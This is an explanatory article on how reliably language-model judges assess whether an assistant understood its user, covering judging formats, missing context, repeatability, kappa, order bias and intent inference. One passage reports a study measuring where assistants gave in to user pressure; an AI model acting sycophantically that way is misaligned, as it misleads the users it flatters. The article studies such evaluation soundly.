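# How reliably language-model judges can tell whether an assistant understood its user

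## What a language-model judge does and what it sees

Language models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to answer requests in ordinary language. In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the model works as an assistant that replies to whatever a person types. Most requests have no single right answer. There are many good ways to turn down an invitation or explain inflation, so a developer can't tell whether a new version of an assistant is better than the old one by comparing its replies with an answer key. People can grade the replies, but slowly. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, note that expert annotators needed substantial effort to annotate a few thousand outputs, which a deployed system can produce in seconds.

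Developers therefore hand much of the grading to a second language model. The practice goes by the name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and the model that does the grading is the judge. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is what is being judged, usually one reply or a whole conversation. *C* is the evaluation context that the judge's operator supplies, such as grading instructions, a list of criteria or a reference answer. The verdict *ŷ* is a score, a preference or a written critique. The judge receives no information about the case beyond *x* and *C*. It has general knowledge from its training, including some sense of what people who write such requests tend to want, but in this basic form it cannot ask the user anything or look anything up.

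### Three forms of judging

Suppose a user pastes in a draft email that turns down a project and asks the assistant to make it "shorter and more confident". A judge can grade the assistant's new version in three usual ways. The simplest is a score for one answer, and a prompt for it might read:

> Below are a user's request and an assistant's reply. Rate the reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Explain your rating briefly, then give the number.

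Prompts of this kind have changed little in three years. The template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is hardly longer than this one.

In a pairwise comparison the judge chooses between two answers:

> Below are a user's request and two replies, A and B. Decide which reply serves the user better. Do not let length or order sway you. Answer A, B or tie.

Small additions to such a prompt can determine which response wins. One pairwise prompt in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tells the judge that, when a request is ambiguous, asking for clarification is more helpful than answering on assumptions. With that instruction, an assistant that first asked who would read the email could beat one that rewrote it immediately. Without it, the judge has to decide which approach is more helpful.

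The third form is a check against a list, or rubric. The judge reads the reply with one criterion at a time:

> Below are a user's request, a reply and one criterion: "The new email is shorter than the draft." Does the reply meet the criterion? Answer yes, partly or no.

A program then adds up the answers by weight. If "shorter than the draft" carries 3 points and "states the refusal plainly" carries 2, a reply that does both earns 5. The judge in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) answers yes, part or no, as in this example, while the one in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives each criterion a whole number from 0 to 4. *EvoRubrics* (2026) allows negative weights for things a reply should not do.

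### Where the practice came from

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" and the standard prompts. Earlier automatic scoring mostly counted the words an answer shared with a reference text, which is a poor measure of an open-ended reply. The paper's alternative, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on which answers were better.

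When ties were excluded, GPT-4 and a human voter picked the same winner on the first question of each pair 85% of the time, and two human voters did so 81% of the time. When ties were included, along with verdicts that flipped when the two answers swapped places, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, compared with 33% for random voting.

Those numbers made the method respectable, but GPT-4 is now long out of date. The MT-Bench voters were also grading answers to questions somebody else had made up, such as a request for a post about a trip to Hawaii, and had no need for the answers themselves. The second half of the study, Chatbot Arena, came closer to real use because people typed their own requests and voted on the two replies. GPT-4 agreed with 87% of their votes when ties were left out. Even so, each vote was a single choice between two replies, and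 Zheng and colleagues say that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure of helpfulness. Whether the assistant had understood what the person wanted was part of that measure, but nobody scored it separately.

The same study offers an early hint that the contents of *C* can matter a great deal. GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials. When the researchers had the same model first solve each problem on its own and then added its solution to the judging prompt as a reference, the failures dropped to 3.

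### What the verdicts are for

The most visible use of language-model judges is still comparing models. A developer runs several assistants on the same requests and reports the judge's average score for each. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat the judge in this setting as a measuring instrument and warn that replacing it can change a score even when the answers stay the same.

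Companies also use judges to monitor assistants already at work. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which covers agents (assistants that can also act through software tools), 52% of respondents used language-model judges and 74% relied on human checking. Every team in its case studies that used a judge also used human review, for example by sending an expert the replies the judge was unsure about. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes such a system at Meta, where agents answer customers on behalf of many separate merchants. Early in its chain of checks, judges decide whether the customer's intent was clear and whether the agent understood it. Luo and Gao acknowledge that the evaluator may lack the facts about a merchant needed to check an answer such as "we ship to that address in three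 days".

The third use is training, in which a developer adjusts an assistant so that its replies score higher. Sometimes the same judge also grades the finished assistant. *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, used a model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both to produce training scores and to grade the finished assistants on four public benchmarks. A bias in that judge could raise both the training scores and the benchmark scores.

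### Who knows what

The user knows the most. He knows his purpose (what he wants the answer for), whether or not he has stated it, and the context, meaning the facts about himself, his situation and any earlier conversation that a good answer depends on. The assistant has the messages he typed and, depending on the product, may also have a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the service), search or tool results, and stored memory from earlier sessions. The judge usually has the transcript of the conversation and its own grading instructions.

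The judge often has less information than the assistant had. Kumar and colleagues report that general-purpose judges see the prompt and the answer, sometimes with a rubric or a reference answer, and that the standard templates have no place for the system prompt, the company's policy or the tools. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) sorts evaluators by what they see. Its plain judge reads the transcript and a log of tool calls. A second judge also gets the policy document that the agent was supposed to follow. The people whose labels served as the reference had the policy and a record of what the agent had changed.

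Some judges are given far less. The in-house judge in *Our Own Jev* (2026) answers three set questions about each session with a coding assistant, but it doesn't read the transcript. A script gives it the first 200 characters of the opening request and a few counts and facts, such as the number of errors and whether a test ran. That may be enough to sort sessions by type, but the 200-character limit would cut off the draft email after two or three lines.

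Another gap arises when an assistant remembers earlier sessions. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) studies assistants that remember a user over as many as 80 sessions, yet the people who checked its automatic evaluator rated helpfulness from the current session alone. With voice assistants, speech-to-text software can change the user's words before the assistant receives them. In one set-up in *EVA-Bench* (2026), the assistant receives only the transcript and the judge is instructed to grade against it, so if the user said "Kin" and the software wrote "Kim", "Kim" counts as right. This is fair to the assistant, which had no way of knowing about the error, but it means that a high score in this set-up doesn't show that the user was understood.

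Kumar and colleagues ran the same judges with and without the material that an answer had to respect. On a set of claims to be checked against documents, three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing document. In one of their cases, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had found did not say. A judge without access to the passages checked this reply three times and found nothing wrong. When given the passages, it saw that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

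The missing item in that experiment was a document, which somebody could supply. You et al. describe newer judges that retrieve missing information themselves, for example by opening web pages or running code again. This is useful when the fact is in a file or on a website, but a user's reasons for asking are often not written down anywhere. Researchers who construct their own test conversations can give the judge the user's goal along with the transcript, as in *DialFork* (2026), but a judge of ordinary conversations seldom has a statement of that goal.

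### The email, in full

Requests like the one about the email are common. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing dominates work-related use. According to the United Nations University's summary of that study, two-thirds of writing requests are for changes to text the user supplies. Many are very short. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) records one that reads, in full, "make it shorter and more concise".

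In the invented case here, the user's manager had written to him two days earlier. She had put his name forward to lead a new project. She knew he was stretched, and asked him to suggest someone else if his answer was no. His draft thanks her for the recommendation, apologises twice, explains his workload at length, declines, and names a colleague who knows the client. He pastes the draft into the assistant and asks for it "shorter and more confident". He does not paste in the manager's message. The assistant returns three sentences:

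> I can't lead this project because my current commitments need my full attention this quarter. I'm confident you will find the right person for it.

This is hard to fault as an answer to the stated request, meaning what the user's words literally ask for. It is shorter and not timid.

He wanted to get out of the project and keep the manager's goodwill, and the new email may damage that goodwill. His draft named a colleague because she had asked him for a name, and it thanked her for a favour. Both details look like padding to anyone who hasn't read her message, but without them the last sentence reads like a brush-off.

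A "confident" tone might be brisk, or calm and warm without grovelling, and the right choice depends on who is reading. The tone can also vary within an email. In the study behind *PersonaMail* (2026), people who used a language model to write delicate emails about pay rises or the end of a collaboration wanted to adjust the tone section by section. This user would probably want a firmer refusal and no change to the thanks.

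He also hopes to learn over the year to write such emails alone. A finished text does little for that, but a reply that also pointed out the second apology and explained why to cut it might help. On a busy afternoon he may not want the lesson, so what he wants that day can conflict with his goal for the year.

| What there is to know | User | Assistant | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft and the request | yes | yes | yes |
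| The manager's message | yes | no | no |
| The wish to keep her goodwill | yes | can guess | can guess |
| The hope to write such emails alone | yes | only if stored memory holds it | rarely |
| The assistant's system prompt and memory | in part | yes | usually not |
| The grading instructions | no | no | yes |

The guesses in the third row can help, since most people who turn down their manager would like to stay on good terms, and a capable judge can infer that from the draft. But suppose a second user sends the same draft with the same request, and his manager is leaving, has already found someone else and only wants a one-line no for her records. For him, the three-sentence version is better than one that keeps the thanks and the name. The two transcripts are identical, so *x* and *C* are identical, and apart from random variation the judge must return the same verdict for both users.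 If seven in ten people behind that transcript were like the first user, a judge that always assumed so would pick the better version seven times in ten, and no judge with the same input could do better on average. More generally, Kumar and colleagues consider an evaluator adequate when its input lets it distinguish cases that deserve different verdicts. A request like this one, which leaves out the information needed to determine the best answer, is an underspecified query.

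A single score also doesn't show which part went wrong. A 9 out of 10 for the three-sentence email could mean that the judge considered the manager's feelings and thought the email wouldn't hurt them, or that it never considered them. Human raters also have trouble judging qualities separately. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that when outsiders rated transcripts of conversations with recommendation systems, many of the separate qualities merged into one overall impression.

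A list of criteria can separate the parts of the judge's task if someone fills it in. With the criteria "shorter than the draft" and "no apologies", the assistant's version passes. If the user, or someone who knows his situation, adds "keeps the thanks and the colleague's name", the same judge can compare the two texts and fail the assistant's version. Checking that criterion is easy, but if nobody adds it, the judge has to work out from the draft alone that it belongs on the list, which is a different and much harder task.

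## Agreement, reliability and validity

Suppose a judge gives the three-sentence email 9 out of 10 for understanding the user. A developer who wants to know whether to trust the score can run the judge again, give the transcript to a different judge, or ask people to grade the reply. The email could get a 9 every time, including from annotators who read the same transcript and have never seen the manager's message, even though the user has sent his manager a brush-off.

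Reliability is how consistent a verdict stays when the same judge repeats it or another judge takes over. Validity is how well the verdict measures what the developer says it measures, in this case whether the assistant understood the user. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take both terms from the social sciences and tie them to two kinds of error. Random errors make a judge unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid. Running the judge again doesn't expose systematic errors, because they push the verdict the same way each time. Agreement with people is evidence of validity only if those people could have known the right answer.

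### Repeating a verdict

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the same input should produce the same output, but on commercial services it often doesn't. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had one fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and maths requests three times, with the same settings and temperature zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the requests changed outcome between pairs of runs, moving between a win for one model, a win for the other and a tie.

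The overall score held steady because the changes mostly cancelled out. From the first run to the second, 56 requests moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Outcomes changed most often where the judge had shown no preference. On a rerun, 43.4% of these changed, compared with about 5% of those where its preference was strong. This judge could compare two models on average, but a single run could not reliably show which reply was better for a particular user.

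Other judges are more consistent. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. The rates are probably lower than Yorke's in part because many of the models compared were further apart in quality. With the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the set of top-ranked models was the same in every run. Switching judges changed the results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve of them held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held with every judge.

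*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges on 29 pairs of good answers, with 50 votes per pair. On average, 13.6% of the votes on a pair went against the majority. Some pairs got the same verdict all 50 times, while about a quarter had more than 20% of votes on the minority side. It took an average of 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote result with 95% probability. This was a hard test because the answers in each pair were close in quality and the temperature was 1. The order of the two answers also varied randomly between votes, which may explain some of the disagreement.

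A developer can make a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open models whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. The best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 79.4% on average in a single run, 79.2% with the randomness switched off, and 80.6% by majority vote over three random runs. Yorke's judge became much more repeatable when it returned only a verdict, with no reasoning. Only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun, but ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of requests.

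### Cohen's kappa

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

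*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contains a case where the correction completely changes the conclusion. The items were 130 readouts from a coding model, not conversations, and a human annotator and a GPT judge assessed whether each was faithful. Their counts were as follows.

| | GPT: yes | GPT: not yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 121 | 1 | 122 |
| Human: not yes | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 128 | 2 | 130 |

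They agreed on 121 + 1 = 122 items, or 93.8%. To find the chance agreement, multiply the two raters' shares for each label and add the results:

$$p_e = \frac{122}{130}\cdot\frac{128}{130} + \frac{8}{130}\cdot\frac{2}{130} = 0.925$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.938 - 0.925}{1 - 0.925} = 0.18$$

A program that answered "yes" to every item would also have agreed with the human on 122 of the 130. The GPT judge's raw agreement was no better, and it missed seven of the eight items that the human rejected. A Claude judge agreed with the human only slightly more often, on 96.2% of the same items, but it caught six of the eight rejected items and its kappa was 0.69.

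The same problem can arise when a judge checks whether assistants understood their users. If the assistants understood in 94% of conversations, a judge that always approves will be right 94% of the time but will miss every failure the developer wanted to find.

Kappa is sensitive to single judgements here because only eight items were rejected. Had the GPT judge caught one more of them, its kappa would have risen from 0.18 to 0.34. Some researchers also argue that kappa is too harsh when one label dominates. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether sympathetic advice overlooks the user's goal, reports a weighted kappa of 0.59 between two judges. It attributes the low value partly to skewed labels and adds other measures, including balanced accuracy (0.75), which gives both labels equal weight however rare one is. Adding these measures is sensible, but skew doesn't fully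 explain the low kappa. One judge found the fault in 30.9% of cases and the other in 20.4%, so they also disagreed about how serious a lapse had to be to count.

Researchers can also use kappa to compare a judge's agreement with itself to its agreement with other judges. In Yorke's study, repeated runs of GPT-4.1 with nothing changed had a kappa of 0.76. GPT-4.1's kappa was 0.55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Higher agreement between judges would not have shown which verdicts were right, because two judges can make the same mistake.

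### Agreement with people

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study comparing judges with human labels. It tested 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes. JudgeBench supplied 350 items, including maths and coding problems, with labels recording which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one answer was marked as better. All the judges ran at temperature zero, and the researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that had it, which may have lowered some judges' performance.

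On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the same winner as the human voter 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51, the highest of the 21 judges. The two measures differed by 34 to 41 points for every judge, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement. The kappa formula doesn't support this explanation. If "A", "B" and "tie" are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably account for much of the gap, because the percentage leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. The warning against relying on percentage agreement still holds, since the 85% figure doesn't show how the judge behaves when people see no clear winner.

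The strongest judges did far better when there was an objectively correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.49 with the voters on MT-Bench and 0.88 with the labels on JudgeBench. Performance on one benchmark poorly predicted performance on the other. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench.

Agreement also depends on how much the rater has to infer. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), GPT-4o and human annotators marked where an assistant gave in to pressure from a user. When the user stated a position openly in a debate, their agreement (kappa) was 0.92. In two other settings, where users often only implied their views and the assistant's replies were less direct, it was 0.69 and 0.63. Each figure is based on only 100 items and an old judge model, and the assistant's less direct replies may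 have lowered agreement as much as the users' implied views did. Still, a developer who validates a judge on conversations where everyone speaks plainly can't assume it will do as well on less direct ones.

Yang and colleagues studied the effect of upgrading a judge by comparing four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of human judgements. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions showed a statistically significant improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size up. On one dataset the largest Qwen3 scored slightly below the smallest, 76.9% against 77.9%. A newer or bigger judge therefore needs checking on the task at hand before its scores replace the old ones.

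### Order and length

Factors unrelated to quality, such as which answer comes first, can affect a judge's choice. Norman and colleagues measured the effect of order by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders and recording how far its rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. Their results show that a judge's choices can be very repeatable and still be wrong.

| Judge | Agreement with itself when repeated | Distance from 50% | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench |
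|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 0.51 | 0.84 |

A judge that always preferred the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw a pair in the same order. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study when trials were repeated, and it also had the strongest order bias. Capable judges tend to have less order bias, but some remains. Yang and colleagues found that, on a set of pairs designed to be tricky, swapping the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results.

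Early judges also had a reputation for rewarding length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the verdict and the difference in length for any of their 21 judges (never above 0.011), although they used only one judging prompt. Yang and colleagues ran a harder test by adding harmless padding to answers, which changed 55% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. With a standard prompt and a recent judge, length is now less of a concern than order.

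### Steady judges that measure something else

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrowed a method from school testing. Examiners use item response theory to work out how much of a pupil's result reflects ability and how much reflects the particular questions. Choi and colleagues gave seven judges the same answers to rate under four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted this model to the scores:

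$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{score} \ge k)}{\Pr(\text{score} < k)} = \alpha\,(\theta - \beta_k)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that an answer scores at least *k*. The answer's quality, *θ*, is the same for every version of the prompt, while each version has its own *α* and *β*. The threshold *β* is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring at least *k*, and *α* is how sharply the judge separates answers above and below it.

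The fitted model gives two figures. The first is how much the judge's use of the scale changes between prompt versions, and the acceptable limit was 10%. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimate, and the acceptable minimum was 0.7. No judge met both standards on every criterion, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both for helpfulness. On whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, marginal reliability ranged from 0.34 to 0.53, though the judges could only answer yes or no, which gives the fitted model little information.

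The quality *θ* in this test is estimated from the judge's own scores, so a judge that consistently rewarded a formal tone would look reliable, but *θ* would then be formality. Choi and colleagues found a similar pattern when judges rated generated and edited images. Marginal reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, higher than for most of the text tasks, but the correlation between the judges' ratings and people's was close to zero.

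A direct test of validity is to change the thing the judge is supposed to measure and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, where seven judges had to decide whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others changed the right answer, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which way each of these latter edits moved the right answer, so that no model was marking its own work. With the judges set to be comparably steady, they kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that called for a different one.

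The same test would work for the email. If a developer restored the thanks and the colleague's name, a judge of whether the reply served the user's purpose should raise its score. Changing the font should not affect the score. Chen and colleagues point out that which edits should matter depends on the criterion, since a change of style is irrelevant to a claim's accuracy but may be exactly what a judge of tone should assess.

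Their study also gives a reason to be careful about using human votes as a standard. A program that used only the surface form of two replies could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a judge can agree with those voters fairly often while taking little account of what the replies mean.

### Whose verdict is the standard

Researchers check a judge against a reference verdict, which for the email could come from at least three people. The user knows what he wanted and can say whether he got it, but he may be pleased with a reply that contains an error. An expert in workplace communication could spot the brush-off in the last sentence, but she doesn't know this manager, and experts disagree about matters such as empathy. A paid annotator sees only the transcript, and may agree with the judge because both missed the reason for naming a colleague.

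The developer should choose the standard according to what she wants to claim. To claim that the assistant understood a particular user, she has to use that user's account of his purpose. If her claim is that most managers would find an email polite, she should ask managers. When the verdicts conflict, merging them into one label hides the most useful finding, which might be that users were satisfied with replies that experts considered harmful.

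Majority labels can also hide how often a judge fails users. Suppose every request divides people seven to three, as the email might, and both preferences are reasonable. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A judge that always picks the more popular version will agree with a random person 70% of the time and with a majority label nearly always. It will look better than a human annotator, even though it picks the wrong version for three users in ten. Kappa doesn't remove the effect. If the popular version is A for half of the requests and B for the other half, kappa is 0.40 between the judge and a person but only 0.16 between two people.

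Some validation studies score agreement in a way that hides unclear cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), which evaluates assistants that carry out tasks, reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and a human rater, but it counted cases the human marked as ambiguous as agreement with the judge. If annotators split seven to three, it is more informative to keep the split and test whether the judge recognises that the request can be read in more than one way.

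### Are human raters any better?

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted language-model judges before establishing that they were valid. Early studies relied almost entirely on convergent validity, showing that a new measure correlates with one that people already accept. This only helps if the accepted measure is sound, and human ratings of text often rest on vague definitions. Their example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies used the same ratings to test judges, but one used a scale from 1 to 3 with its own definition of fluency, another used a scale up to 100, and a third gave no definition. A correlation between such scores may be comparing measurements of different things. Chehbouni and colleagues add that judges often mix up separate qualities,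 such as fluency and relevance, so a score may measure something other than its label.

Defenders of language-model judges usually point out that people disagree with each other too. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and a judge labelled whether a submission relied on memorised knowledge. The judge's kappa with the experts' combined label was 0.77, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. Yang and colleagues found that on one dataset the best judge agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.56). On another dataset, the best judge agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other (0.75 against 0.92).

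The upper limit that human agreement sets for a judge can also change. Haldar and Hockenmaier report that SummEval's experts began with a kappa of 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and reached 0.71 in a second round. They also point out that existing benchmarks rarely record whether a human rater would give the same answer twice. We therefore don't know whether the model judges in the repetition studies flip their answers more than a person would.

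The defence is a good reason to replace an annotator with a judge when annotators do the job adequately, but it doesn't answer Chehbouni and colleagues' objection about validity. If neither the annotator nor the judge has access to the user's reason for wanting the email, the judge can match human performance exactly and both can be wrong.

### What a developer should report

Norman and colleagues propose a minimum set of checks for developers to run before deploying a judge: report kappa beside raw agreement, show the judge every pair in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks with different kinds of label. Yorke adds that each version of the judging prompt needs its own repeat tests, because some versions give much more consistent results than others. These checks would identify many unreliable judges, but they don't establish what the score measures.

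*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question with a form for developers to fill in. The form has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. The paper treats validity as a property of a particular use of a score, so a judge that worked for news summaries needs testing again before it grades replies to people who want help with a difficult email.

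The developer of a judge of whether assistants understand their users would record on the context card where the conversations came from, who will use the scores and what background the evaluators have. Background can change the labels. In research the paper cites, annotators familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with those who were not. On the criteria card, the developer would describe what she is trying to evaluate, what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. She would have to say whether "understood" covers only the stated request or also the purpose behind it. Another question is whether the concept should be evaluated at all, and a developer might reasonably answer no if her transcripts rarely reveal the user's purpose.

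The trial phase requires a small test set with both random and difficult cases. Two users who send the same draft to very different managers would make a good difficult case. The card for the final set-up should list the exact model, the date of use, the full prompt and the method of calculating the score.

The last card should give results broken down as well as averaged, because an average can hide differences between criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of replies to users showing signs of psychosis, three judges had an average kappa of 0.66 with the human consensus, but kappa on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. The card should also state what harm a wrong score could cause and how often the developer will retest the judge.

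Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues developed the cards around text summarisation, safety training and data labelling, and they warn that the cards may not suit every other use. They don't report testing whether developers who complete the cards end up with better judges.

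## Intent and what the conversation leaves unsaid

Before asking whether an assistant understood its user, a developer has to decide what there was to understand. The man with the email explicitly asked for a "shorter and more confident" text. His purpose was to get out of the project and keep his manager's goodwill. He also had standards he would never think to mention and would notice only if the assistant broke them, such as that the email should not invent a reason for refusing.

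Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its assistant Claude should behave, describes helpfulness in similar layers. The first is the user's immediate desires, which Claude should read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want new content. The second is the user's final goals. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. The third is the user's unspoken standards, which the constitution calls "background desiderata". The same programmer would object if Claude wrote the fix in a different programming language, though he wouldn't list that among his goals. The constitution also covers the user's right to make his own decisions, and his wellbeing.

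By this account, the three-sentence email may not satisfy even the user's immediate desire, since cutting the thanks and the colleague's name changed the content as well as the style. It also puts the final goal at risk. The constitution tells Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but a judge reading a finished transcript can't ask the user what they meant.

Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use an exact definition of the gap between a stated goal and a true one. In their example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay his rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from his current account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees. In simplified notation, the stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if there is a sequence of steps *π* for which

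$$R(\pi) \supseteq G_{\text{stated}} \quad \text{but} \quad R(\pi) \not\supseteq G^{*}$$

Here *R*(*π*) is the set of facts that are true after the chatbot carries out *π*. *G*<sub>stated</sub> contains what the customer asked for, and *G*\* contains everything he wanted, including what he assumed the chatbot knew. If the chatbot pays the rent immediately, it achieves everything in *G*<sub>stated</sub> but misses part of *G*\*.

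By this definition, nearly every short request is misaligned, because it could be fulfilled in a bad way. A judge has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular reply does so.

### The argument from missing evidence

A judge, however capable, can't verify a user's unstated intent, so it can't verify that a reply served that particular user. Whether a reply serves a user depends on his purpose, and users with different purposes can produce the same transcript, which is all the judge has.

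The argument doesn't apply to every request, because the purpose sometimes makes no difference. The answer to "what is 15% of 240?" is 36 whether the user is leaving a tip or pricing a sale. A reply that fails the stated request will usually fail every purpose behind it too. If the assistant had made the email longer and more apologetic, a judge could have marked the reply down without knowing anything about the manager. An assistant can also cover several purposes, for example by offering a one-line refusal and a warmer version that keeps the thanks, and a judge can check that from the transcript alone.

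But many requests leave something important open. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 queries sent to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. Sometimes the goal is unclear. "Help me work on this text", for example, could mean translating or summarising it. Other requests have a clear goal but lack details, as when someone asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget. Later messages may fill the gap, but many conversations end before they do.

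Judges also sometimes have more than the transcript. A developer can supply customer records, a company policy or a statement of the user's goal, and the more this material reveals about the user's purpose, the weaker the argument becomes.

A more serious objection is that people often infer each other's purposes from a few words. If a stranger with a suitcase asks the way to the station, a helpful passer-by will mention that the trains aren't running today, because the question and the suitcase are enough evidence that the stranger wants to catch one. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human conversation, so perhaps a judge can make the same inferences.

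It can make many of them, but an inference of this kind gives a probability. Write *t* for the transcript, *r* for the reply and *p* for a possible purpose, and let *s*(*r*, *p*) be 1 if the reply would serve that purpose and 0 if it would not. Then

$$\Pr(r \text{ serves the user} \mid t) = \sum_{p} \Pr(p \mid t)\; s(r, p)$$

If seven in ten people who send the draft want to keep their manager's goodwill, as assumed earlier, the three-sentence email has a 0.3 chance of serving its user. Even a judge that gets these odds right is still making an informed guess about any one user. The passer-by is guessing too, but he can see the suitcase, and the stranger can correct him.

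The formula also shows that judging intent involves two abilities. When someone has stated the purpose, the judge only has to work out *s*(*r*, *p*) by checking the reply against it. When nobody has, the judge must also estimate Pr(*p* | *t*), the probability of each purpose given the transcript. A judge could be excellent at checking replies against stated purposes and poor at inferring unstated ones, so a test of the first ability is weak evidence about the second.

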